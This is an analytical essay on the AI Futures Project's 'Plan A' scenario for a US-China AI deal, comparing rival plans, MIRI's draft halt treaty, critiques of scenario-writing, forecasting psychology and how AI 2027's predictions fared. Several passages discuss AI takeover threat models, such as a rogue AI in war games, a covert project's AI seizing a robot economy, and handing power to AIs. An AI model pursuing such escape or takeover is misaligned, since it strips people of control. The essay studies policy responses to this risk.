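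Intelligence agencies have begun to use AI in games. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes war games about how officers might work with AI assistants, supported by a platform in which language models can play. These games were not about an intelligence explosion, but using language models as players could make the samples larger. A game takes eight to 14 people four hours, so 100 games take 3,200 to 5,600 hours of players' time. Language models could play thousands of games, though copies of one model might all make the same mistakes, much as a single author would.

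### What players notice and what writers notice

Players may look for moves that an author can overlook because they don't suit the plot. Players can also come across consequences that nobody was trying to test. In the game with the wiser Chinese government, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan more important because new chips now made up a larger share of the total. If a month's production normally adds 3% to the world's chips, it adds 30% once nine-tenths of them are gone. The same would happen to some degree if governments carried out Plan A's threat to destroy each other's newer data centres, and whoever held the chip factories would then have a large advantage.

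Organisers can also change one assumption and play again, as they did when they gave China the better government. Testing the same change by writing a second Plan A would take months.

But a facilitator under time pressure has to simplify. In Intelligence Rising, players could make cheating harder by putting effort into verification, without having to specify which device they would use or how long it would take to build. The AI Futures Project noticed while writing that the technology was missing. Teams playing governments in Intelligence Rising also struggled to invent effective policies. A rule as unusual as total research transparency is more likely to come from people who have months to think about it.

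Writers can also follow a plan for longer than players can. At two months a turn, players would need about 66 turns, or roughly 40 hours, to get from 2029 to 2040. Longer turns save time but hide the fastest events. With two-year turns, AI 2027's progress from automated coding to superintelligence would take less than half a turn. Several groups of players reached the AI Futures Project's three-way contest with the rogue AI, but none had time to finish it, so it is a good place for a writer to take over.

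Strangers can also criticise a published story, as 1a3orn did with the 2031 phone call. With a game, most outsiders have only a brief summary, and players may have promised not to reveal who did what.

That phone call would be easy to play. One person could play the president and another Xi, with an hour to agree on what to do about the Chinese company's discovery. Running it with twenty pairs would give a rough idea of how often Xi accepts a ban, what he demands in return and how often the call ends the Deal. The players might not decide as the real leaders would, but the person playing Xi would at least be free to refuse.

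## Rival plans and a draft treaty: the same problem in other forms

Readers of Plan A can replay one decision themselves, because the website lets them choose which plan the United States follows. Besides the main story, the AI Futures Project sketches four others:

- Plan B: slow down at home and sabotage China's AI effort, so that the United States stays ahead.
- Plan C: spend the American lead on safety research, then build superintelligence just before a rival can.
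- Plan D: race to superintelligence.
- Plan S: shut down the development of more advanced AI.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project announcement, Kokotajlo said he gave these stories less detail than the main one and let some, such as B and S, trail off without a definite outcome. The comparison is fairer to C and D than their lack of detail suggests, because AI 2027 had already told similar stories at length. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, describes C as roughly the AI 2027 scenario with a bit more awareness, and D as the path the world was mostly still on in July 2026. B and S have no such longer version, though the authors think S might be better than Plan A.

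### Plans without an agreement

The United States accepts verification in Plan A, but in Plans B, C and D it won't let China verify American compliance, so talks between the two governments fail. Both decisions are assumptions of the scenarios, so the failed talks are not evidence against Plans B, C or D. They mainly keep the plans distinct, since if the United States accepted inspections, it would be carrying out something like Plan A.

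This leaves out a plausible sequence in which one plan leads to another. The United States might start with C, use its lead to work on safety, and find that China had caught up. Both governments might then consider the race even and have more reason to make a deal than they had a year earlier.

The equilibrium question is hardest to answer for Plan B. Suppose China is eight months behind and American hackers halve the speed of its research. The lead grows to 16 months, which may still be too short, since Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that solving alignment would probably take more than a year. China would also have a strong reason to retaliate. If it halved the speed of American research in return, both countries would slow down without having negotiated it, but they would be attacking each other the whole time. The writer would have to explain why the attacks never spread beyond data centres.

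Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends Plan C as a backup. In his version, the AI companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as they can stay ahead of the nearest company that doesn't take it seriously. They use AIs on the brink of superintelligence for alignment research, then release a superintelligence, which they hope is aligned, at the last possible moment. Alexander calls this dangerous, but he finds it hard to think of a better plan for a world that can't get a global pause in time. He wants people to work as hard as they can for a global pause and prepare Plan C in case they fail.

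Plan C requires the companies to know how far ahead they are. If they think they have six months and spend five on safety, but a rival is only four months behind, the rival overtakes them. If they stop the safety work after three months in case their lead is shorter than they think, they waste part of it. A racing rival has no reason to tell them the true figure. Each company in the joint pause could also gain by resuming early, so the companies need some way to check on each other even without a treaty.

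### The case for a shutdown

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. In comments quoted by thezvi, he objects to the stage at which people and AIs work on alignment together, because he expects them to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

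Plan S also has a simpler rule. Officials refuse all new training until there is a very strong consensus that it is safe. Under Plan A, they must judge one model and method after another for years, while companies press them to continue. One reader argued that a ban on further progress is a natural stopping point, and that an agreement that moved past it might be weaker. In a discussion of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a commenter thought the political momentum in September 2026 was much more towards S than A.

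Lifland prefers Plan A mainly because he thinks a deal might not last. He puts the risk that it dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years at roughly 35–40%. If it dissolved after three years, Plan A would have produced useful alignment research with the help of better AIs, while Plan S would mostly have gained time.

Lifland concedes that the first phase of Plan S is harder to get wrong, because nobody can scale up AI too fast by misjudging its safety. Suppose, using invented figures, that such misjudgements make Plan A 10 percentage points more dangerous than Plan S, but that Plan A's alignment research lowers the danger by 20 points if the deal collapses. Plan A is then safer only if the chance of collapse is above 50%.

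Lifland has said that if the risk of collapse were very low, Plan A and Plan S, the shutdown plan, would be close in value, with Plan S potentially better. When a reader doubted that people could control AIs as capable as top experts, the authors replied that governments would then need to pause at whatever lower level they could control. If that level were today's, Plan A would become Plan S.

Even then, Lifland would want the halt to end, probably within 30 to 100 years, because of dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects. A full story of Plan S would need to show how the halt ends. Larsen lists several conditions for resuming, including progress on alignment, reliable lie detectors, and the uploading or enhancement of human minds. The writer would have to choose one and say who decides that the world has met it.

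One reader wanted to use the time to make people more intelligent. Kokotajlo thought it would take at least about 40 years to substantially raise the whole population's intelligence, and that more intelligent people might build superintelligence faster. With a 5% risk of collapse each year, an agreement has only about a 13% chance of lasting 40 years.

Readers and authors tested one version of Plan S by exchanging short stories in the comments. In reply to the reader who wanted to dismantle the chip supply chain, one author imagined a 2040 in which people have learned to live without computers, negotiations about restarting AI have stalled, and a covert project with 100,000 chips is a few years from automating AI research. That project would be ahead of everyone, whereas in Plan A it would be far behind the legal projects.

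The reader replied that most chips break after about five years and that the project couldn't easily replace them. Its AI would also have no robot economy to take over, so it would have to build factories that other countries could see and bomb. The reader thought the chance of spies finding the project was above 70%. The author had already said it wasn't obvious which way such a story would go. The exchange is much shorter than Plan A, but it showed that the shutdown depends partly on how long chips last and whether a project can replace them secretly.

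### Limiting chips while software improves

A Lightcone contributor to Plan A prefers either a halt of more than 25 years or a variant he calls "Plan A*". Like Davidson's proposal, Plan A* restricts chips heavily and lets algorithms advance. He thinks it would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible worlds. Larsen agrees that limits on compute would be easier to enforce than Plan A's limits on algorithms.

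How much time the variant gains depends on how severe the limits are. Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut in compute makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with a plausible range of 3.5 to eight. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, stretching a one-year explosion to 15 years would take a cut of about 30-fold, or from 20-fold to about 145-fold across Larsen's range. Stopping construction of new data centres would therefore be far too little, unless full automation of AI research was still many years away. Governments would have to stop most existing chips from being used for research.

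### A shutdown in legal form

In November 2025, eight months before Plan A came out, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty for a long halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the treaty's full text, with commentary and precedents from existing treaties. Its articles cover definitions, limits on training, chips, research, inspections and disputes. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades, and people would keep using today's AI in the meantime.

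The limits on training apply to the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. Governments could change the limit later.

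Governments would also find existing chips, track new ones and monitor how owners use them. Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft gives exact numbers, so a reader can check whether they fit together. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the upper limit on training, so the two rules support each other. But the same chips would pass the lower limit in about 18 days, so a laboratory could use chips that no inspector watches to complete a run that legally requires approval. To learn of the run, the coalition would have to rely on the laboratory to report itself, on a whistleblower or on some other source.

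Better methods would weaken the upper limit. If training became twice as efficient every year, a legal run could match DeepSeek-R1 after two years. The draft therefore restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Governments would enforce this through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other powerful states could join later, but Scher and colleagues want few members so that the agreement can change quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. A government that suspected a breach could ask for an explanation, take its complaint to the agreement's institutions and request an inspection. Members could answer a violation with sanctions or visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt a project to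 build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI, end America's technological lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and impose costs on industry. They also see some danger of authoritarian abuse, though less than on the present course.

### Who bans a method

Both documents have to address research that might be dangerous. Plan A relies on a majority vote weighted by bargaining power, and *Total research transparency would be nice* describes transparency as the main way governments decide what to regulate. In the 2031 dispute, though, the two presidents end up making the decision.

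The draft agreement moves much of this decision earlier, because its drafters have to define restricted research before anyone makes the discovery. That definition is hard to write. Suppose a hospital's researchers find a way for a small model to learn from a few dozen scans. Their training run is far below the lower limit, but the method might also let a general model learn new jobs from very little data, which is what worries the American regulators in 2031.

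If the drafters define restricted research by its purpose, the hospital can continue, but an AI company doing the same work could call it medical. If they define it by its likely effects, officials have to predict the effects of research that nobody has done yet. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible but may extend them to new kinds of AI that seem likely to lead to superintelligence, and someone would still have to decide which kinds those are.

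A council of two can only vote unanimously or tie. If both governments have to approve changes to the list of banned research, a tie leaves the list as it is, so methods already on it stay banned and new ones stay legal. This is a poor rule for unexpected discoveries, but companies would know what they may do while the governments argue, which is unclear in the 2031 dispute. The United States could still respond to a tie by threatening sanctions or sabotage, and the two leaders might still have the same phone call.

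The two systems also differ in who would notice a problem. Under Plan A, thousands of scientists can read about a dangerous method, but so can anyone who wants to use it. Under the draft agreement, fewer people learn the method and fewer can report it. If ten people work on banned research in secret, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is about 40%. A government running its own project would probably choose people much less likely to talk.

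### What each form lets the author skip

A draft treaty can start from the point where governments are ready to sign. Scher and colleagues discuss why governments might be ready, and expect other countries to join once they understand the risks better. That expectation resembles the "awakening" theory of politics that Friedman criticises in Plan A. Scher and colleagues also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable by the standards governments apply to nuclear power and other dangers.

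Whether a 10% risk gives the United States a reason to sign depends on how much worse extinction would be than losing the race. In the earlier example, which assumed a catastrophe was no worse than losing, the United States should sign only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 25%. On the same scale, where winning is worth 100 points more than losing, a 10% risk is enough if extinction is more than 120 points worse than losing. Many people would rate extinction that much worse, but a story would have to show a president who does and who can persuade Congress.

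A story would also have to show how people react. The draft mentions costs to financial markets, and a writer would have to describe the day the markets open after the announcement. In the AI Futures Project discussion, one reader guessed that the initial crash under Plan A would be 30% to 50% as large as the crash from dismantling the chip industry. The reader considered the crash and the companies' protests among the main political barriers to either plan. A president who expected them might delay signing until after an election, while AI kept advancing.

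The order of events matters too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause together, somebody else would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They say that sanctions could persuade reluctant countries and that the coalition could suppress AI projects that stayed outside. The writer of a dated story would have to name the third country, because suppressing an AI project in France, an American ally with nuclear weapons, would be very different from suppressing one in a small country that depends on American trade.

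An appendix to the draft does describe stages that build up from the present world to the full agreement. Those stages would be a good starting point for a story with dates and named leaders.

Plan A has the opposite gap. It includes an example of a regulatory process, but Larsen says the authors are especially uncertain about domestic governance, and he invites others to design a regulator that companies can't capture. The international rule about bargaining power is even less specific. A lawyer drafting it would have to specify how to measure each country's share. If votes followed Davidson's figures for compute in 2040, Chinese negotiators would probably notice before signing that the rule put China at a disadvantage. The United States would have 35% and China 20%, so the United States would need allies with just over 15% to ban a Chinese method, while China would need allies with just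 over 30% to ban an American one.

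## Does a detailed story improve judgement or distort it?

Readers of Plan A can easily overlook its missing voting formula, because the next scene shows the countries reaching a sensible decision. Several critics think the form itself is at fault and that a long, dated story makes both its readers and its writers more confident than they should be. Psychologists have tested versions of that claim since the 1970s. AI 2027, now 20 months old, offers a more direct test, because anyone can compare its timeline with what has happened.

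### Forecast, hope or concession

Richard Ngo spent about a year as a paid, part-time critic of the AI Futures Project's drafts. The group acted on some of his objections and asked him to publish the rest alongside the launch. He called the result "Selective Optimism". Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, answers much of it.

Ngo describes Plan A as an optimistic forecast, something between a prediction and a set of recommendations. He thinks the form is good at showing how the details of a good future could fit together. But a reader can't tell whether an event is in the story because the authors want it, don't mind it, or dislike it but think it realistic. The AI Futures Project launch post has the same ambiguity. It calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction" and then adds that the authors find it plausible enough to aim for.

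Ngo's main example is the handover of power to AIs in 2040. It could be the best outcome the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or a good one that they expect to be easy to sell. Ngo would want a far slower handover. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust the AIs in 2039, and they hand over power the year after. He doubts that most people could understand such a change in that time, let alone consent to it. The authors may well agree with him but think that nothing slower is feasible. Readers can't tell, because the story leaves out both undesirable and implausible futures, and a slower handover could be either.

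He also points out that choosing how optimistic to be is a political act. Plan A promises that the slowdown will still bring "five centuries in five years", a pace that Ngo suspects even opponents of a slowdown would find destabilising. If the authors chose this pace because they thought voters would reject anything slower, they have made a slower one harder to ask for, because its opponents can now cite safety advocates who recommended a fast one.

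In reply, Larsen pointed to the supplement that separates what the authors recommend from what they only expect. The supplement helps an official who is seriously studying the plan, but not people who know only the title. Ngo expects many of them to hear a one-sentence summary in which the authors want AIs to take power by 2040. Ngo had advised the group to remove every date after the Deal, since the pace from then on should depend on alignment research and on what citizens vote for. Mowshowitz rejects this because he thinks a story of this kind needs dates, and that critics would otherwise have first complained that they were missing.

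Both have a point, but about different parts of the story. The dates before the Deal were useful because they showed that engineers would have to start on verification technology before any president had asked for it. After the Deal, the order of events and how long they take are mostly what matter, such as how many years a covert project needs. Dates like "five years after the Deal" would have kept nearly all of that without naming a year for the handover.

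Ngo also objects on the equilibrium question, comparing the authors to John von Neumann, who helped found game theory and reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Ngo thinks von Neumann's reasoning was too abstract and that many practical frictions kept the two powers from the outcome von Neumann thought inevitable. He sees similar frictions now. Republicans and Democrats each fear what the other side could do with AI, and China's leaders care strongly about domestic stability, so both governments may become cautious well before superintelligence. Writers who treat a race as the default may make one more likely.

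Mowshowitz replies that people in Washington already talk about a race and would dismiss a story that ignored the distrust between the two countries. That explains the authors' choice, but it doesn't show that a race would happen. A writer could partly answer Ngo's objection by asking what serves each party, ministry and company, as well as each country.

### Krier's case for trial and error

Séb Krier objects to scenarios in general because the writer fixes some assumptions at the start and readers then have to argue within them. He thinks it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome, and that the amount of detail can make the scenario look more coherent than it is.

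The AI Futures Project found that writing a detailed story exposed conflicts between its ideas. According to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, its writers often drafted an idea they liked, discovered that it contradicted another part of the story, and had to give up one or the other. They recommend that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each try to write out a coherent vision of their own.

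Finding contradictions in a story is useful because two contradictory ideas can't both be right, but a story without contradictions may still be false. Andy Masley, an early reviewer whom Mowshowitz quotes, says he has no idea how hard alignment is or how far AI can replace people in the economy. Once he granted the scenario's assumptions, he was surprised at how difficult it was to find holes in its conclusions. That reflects well on the drafting, but it also worries Krier, because a less careful reader will forget having granted those assumptions.

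Krier also objects to large plans made in advance. He says governments usually draft strategies that keep their options open, whereas Plan A is a step-by-step guide reasoned out from first principles. He prefers the trial and error that societies have always relied on, with precautions for a few dangers such as engineered diseases. Researchers learn about AI by building it, and he thinks a pause at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have left them far worse off.

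The group accepts the point about GPT-2, so it would pause only at the highest level of ability that people can still control. It also argues that Plan A allows about ten years of trial and error, compared with a few months in a race. Its example of planning is the Allied invasion of Normandy in 1944, which illustrates Kokotajlo's point that nobody wins a war without planning.

Normandy is an imperfect comparison, since the Allied commanders could command their own armies and nobody can command both Washington and Beijing. The argument about trial and error depends on whether people will survive their errors and have time to correct them. Krier doesn't expect a sudden, uncontrollable leap in AI's abilities. If AI improves gradually over 20 years, he is right that a fixed sequence of steps would waste much of what people learn along the way. If the critical period lasts a few months, there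 may be time for only one trial. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast AI will progress, which arguments about planning or stories can't settle.

One reader of the exchange added that total research transparency is a very big change to make at the start. Someone could fairly say that Plan A commits the world to too much in advance, even if it leaves room to experiment later.

### Why added detail persuades

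*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) provides the best-known evidence on Krier's side. Adding an event to a prediction can never make it more probable, because two things can't both happen more often than one of them does. Yet people judge the longer prediction to be more probable when the added event makes it sound more typical or supplies a cause.

In the most famous test, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

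Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a conference in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman divided 115 of them into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

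*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension of relations without an invasion. The most likely explanation is that the forecasters who read about Poland were given a reason for the suspension, while the others had to think of one themselves.

Plan A gives reasons like this throughout. "The United States and China sign an AI agreement in 2029" sounds far-fetched to many people. It sounds less far-fetched when the story first describes an election about AI, a worried president and a Chinese government that knows it is behind, even though the agreement and all those events together are less likely than the agreement alone.

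Asking for counts instead of percentages can make this mistake less common. In another test, people estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group a higher figure. When the question was how many men out of 100, only about 25% did. A reader of Plan A could likewise ask in how many of 100 possible futures the Deal gets signed, and in how many of those it lasts until 2040.

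These experiments also used one-sentence predictions that came without an author's estimate of the odds. Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5% to 20%, so writing 13 years of detail has not convinced its writers that it will. Their readers may not notice those figures, though.

### What a story does to the person who writes it

Writers face a different risk, because spending months imagining one future may make it seem more likely to them. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. After only a few minutes, each group thought the victory it had imagined was more likely.

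Stories about one's own plans are also prone to what Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy: people expect their projects to go faster than similar projects have gone before. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured it in 1994 with 37 students who were writing honours theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took 56, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

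Buehler and his colleagues found that people making such predictions think mainly about the steps ahead and seldom about how their last project went. In another experiment, they asked some students to recall past assignments and then describe how the new one could plausibly take as long as those had. About 60% of these students finished by their predicted date, twice the usual share. They had still imagined a story about the future, but had based it on their past experience.

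Asking for a gloomier story doesn't seem to be enough to correct a prediction. In experiments that Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues published in 2000, people who wrote pessimistic accounts of how a task might go hardly changed their predictions, because they didn't find those accounts believable. Plan A includes a branch in which regulators approve a dangerous system. The branch is useful to readers, but writing it may have done little to correct the dates in the main story.

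Comparing a date with the historical record probably improves judgement more. American and Russian negotiators took about a year to agree on New START, and the treaty came into force ten months after it was signed. It replaced an existing treaty, and both governments had decades of practice at arms control. A president who takes office in January 2029 would have less than a year to negotiate the Deal with a country that has never accepted anything like it. Both governments could move faster in an emergency, but then the story depends on an emergency happening.

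Detail can also make people more realistic. In 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people how long they would need for jobs such as their holiday shopping. Those who first listed the parts of the job gave longer estimates. A writer does something similar by listing everything that has to be ready before inspectors can enter a data centre. The AI Futures Project noticed the missing technology this way. So it matters whether the details are tasks still to be done or events that go well.

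### Experts who imagined too many futures

One proposed remedy for becoming attached to one future is to write many. Philip Tetlock tested something close to this on specialists in politics and economics. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on 284 experts whose forecasts he followed for nearly 20 years. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that the usual question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. The expert divided ten points among them, so the total was always ten.

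In the scenario exercises, experts on Canada and Japan worked through several detailed futures and judged how likely each was. For instance, Quebec might leave Canada after an economic crisis or a failed constitutional deal. Each route seemed fairly likely once an expert had pictured it, and the probabilities added up to well over 100%. Most of the imagined upheavals never happened, so the exercise made many forecasts worse.

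The scenario exercises did the most harm to the better forecasters, whom Tetlock called foxes. Foxes draw on many different ideas, while hedgehogs explain everything with one big idea. Foxes are usually more willing to change their minds. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, foxes adjusted their beliefs 59% as much as the evidence warranted, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. In the exercises, the same openness led foxes to take too many stories seriously, while hedgehogs dismissed most of them.

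If people took up the AI Futures Project's invitation and wrote a dozen scenarios as vivid as Plan A, a fair-minded official reading them all might give each one a 20% chance, for a total of 240%. To correct this, the official would need to make the probabilities add up to 100%, with a share set aside for futures that nobody has written. Participants in Tetlock's later forecasting tournament received training in this. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes lessons of less than an hour a year in either probability or scenario development. The scenario lessons covered best and worst cases, hidden assumptions and probabilities that sum to 100%. Collins counts this training among the rare kinds that measurably improve judgement.

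### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why. People often hold back doubts about a plan their colleagues like, and a premortem makes voicing those doubts part of the task.

Klein based the method partly on a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked people to explain events that were either past or future, and either certain or only possible. People gave longer explanations, with more concrete actions, when the event was certain. Whether it was past or future made little difference. Klein later wrote that people are 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an event when they imagine it has already happened, and many management guides repeat the figure. The experiment doesn't support this claim, because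 the researchers didn't check whether people's explanations were correct.

Someone writing a hopeful scenario treats the plan's success as certain, as these participants did with their event, and should expect to come up with many concrete reasons why the plan works. A premortem uses the same technique but treats failure as certain, so it produces reasons why the plan would fail.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010. They gave 178 people a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, others criticised the plan in more ordinary ways, such as listing its pros and cons or only its cons, and a comparison group did neither. The premortem lowered people's ratings of their confidence in the plan more than the other methods did. This is helpful if people start out overconfident, as planners usually do, but the experiment didn't show that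 a premortem finds the faults that matter or leads to a better plan.

Most of this evidence counts against writing a hopeful story and stopping there. Carroll's voters and the thesis students both resemble an author writing Plan A in the usual way. Davidson and 1a3orn came much closer to running a premortem. They started from the collapse of the Deal or from a quarrel between its members, and they found faults that Plan A's authors had missed or had thought less serious. Scenario scrutiny falls somewhere between a hopeful story and a premortem, because the author tries to make the plan succeed while watching for the point where it stops being believable. There seems to be no controlled experiment on it. Researchers could give the same proposal to three sets of teams and have one set write a story, one a memo and one a premortem. Specialists who didn't know which method each team had used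 could then count the genuine flaws each team found.

### Ten steps at 85% each

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI evaluator Apollo Research, says in a comment reproduced by thezvi that he first thought Plan A was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right, then decided that the problem was simply very hard. His first reaction is the opposite of the forecasters' mistake in Istanbul, and the arithmetic behind it is sound. If a plan needs ten independent steps and each has an 85% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.85^10, or about 20%.

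The steps of a political plan are rarely independent, though. A crisis frightening enough to make a president propose the Deal would also make Congress more willing to pay for inspectors and China more willing to sign. Suppose there is an even chance that conditions favor cooperation. If they do, each step has a 97% chance of success, and if they don't, each has a 73% chance. The average chance for each step is still 85%, but the chance that all ten succeed nearly doubles.

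A plan can also work despite some failures. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, says the plan still works fairly well if governments carry out only part of it or do it badly, because verification and strong transparency would help a lot by themselves.

| Assumption about the ten steps | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|
| Independent, and all ten are necessary | 20% |
| All ten are necessary, but they depend on a shared political mood | 39% |
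| Independent, and the plan survives one failure | 54% |
| Independent, and the plan survives two failures | 82% |

The bottom rows count all failures equally, which makes Plan A look better than it should. Governments could drop the payments to citizens without restarting the race. But if they kept building data centres and never agreed on how to destroy them, they would have the compute overhang and no protection from it. Failures can also share a cause, such as a war over Taiwan, which could undo most of the steps at once.

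Even if the 20% estimate is correct, whether to try the plan also depends on the alternatives and on what a failed attempt leaves behind. Suppose, using invented figures, that a race ends well 30% of the time and a completed Plan A ends well 90% of the time. The plan has a 20% chance of completion, and if it fails, the race resumes. If the failed attempt does no harm, the overall chance of a good ending is 42%, which is better than racing from the start. If the failed attempt makes the later race so much faster that only 10% of such races end well, the overall chance falls to 26%, which is worse. The attempt breaks even if 15% of the later races end well. Someone who thinks the plan is unlikely to be completed should therefore worry less about the 20% estimate and more about how a failed attempt would affect the later race.

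The comparison also has to count the steps a rival plan leaves out. "Win the race and share the benefits" states two steps, which at 85% each give a 72% chance of success. It also requires somebody to keep control of the AI, prevent a war with the countries that lost, and stop the winner from keeping everything. If the slogan omits eight such steps, its chance is also 20%, and nobody has examined those eight. This is part of why Alexander wants people to compare other proposals with Plan A. Tyler John, who works on verification, told Hobbhahn that he shared Hobbhahn's first reaction and still wanted "more nimble plans". That is reasonable if those plans need fewer things to go right, rather than just listing fewer of them.

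### AI 2027 on technology

AI 2027 was a forecast, so readers can use its record to judge how far to trust the same group's dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026). They compared 15 numerical predictions with events and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the story. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

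| Prediction | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

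The test score had started at 72%, so it rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that participants in a public survey from the same year were also too optimistic about the score. They expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the best model reached 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, whereas AI 2027's forecast of the leading company's revenue was nearly right.

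The 65% is an average by category. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors averaged by category because seven of the 15 were about compute, which they think is a weaker sign of progress. To their credit, this gave them the lower score. But some of what they graded as correct was easy to get right. They admit that several descriptions of how companies train models were already true when they published them.

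The group graded the story again in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the story's pace. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of questions, because the August grading leaves out the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, where AI 2027 had done badly. But the story's section for early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. If progress continued at 75% of the story's pace, AI would reach a milestone called the Automated Coder in mid-2027, when the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. At 60%, AI would reach it in early 2028. As of late November, the August grading was still the latest one on the AI Futures Project blog.

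Outsiders have reached similar conclusions. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matters because its forecasters had contributed to AI 2027's timeline and had been the most sceptical people involved. A year later they found many of the story's details uncomfortably close to reality and moved their forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. In the story, an AI that learns to write code becomes a good hacker as a side effect. In April 2026 Anthropic reported the same side effect in Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and did not release the model to the public.

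By April, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) had rated 27 of the 53 predictions it follows as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as too early to test. It judged that the hacking had arrived about a year early, and that risks in general were arriving before the abilities that were supposed to cause them. It rated none of the predictions as wrong, which suggests lenient marking, since "emerging" can include predictions that have mostly not come true.

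Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, calls its predictions "frighteningly accurate", though Kokotajlo says it overestimated AI's effect on persuasion and propaganda. Two good results from one forecaster are impressive, but people are more likely to revisit a scenario that came true than one that didn't.

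Ngo thinks scores like these can mislead. He argues that someone in 2016 who saw today's test results would have expected AI to have transformed politics, science or office work, but it had not done so by July 2026. He expects the gap between what AI can do and what it changes to persist, and criticizes Plan A for assuming a sharp takeoff. Kokotajlo strongly disagreed, replying that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than AI 2027 predicted, and that speeding up AI research inside the companies is itself an effect on the world, probably the most important one. The record so far supports Kokotajlo on AI research and revenue. It provides little evidence about robots or an economy that grows by 50% in a year, which AI 2027 did not predict this early.

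### AI 2027 on politics

The political record is more mixed and much harder to score. FutureSearch lists several parallels in Washington. In the story, the Pentagon quietly begins to hire the leading AI company in early 2026. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In the story, the company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety in May 2027. In February 2026, the defence secretary declared the whole of Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, though a judge later blocked the order. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, as officials do in the story.

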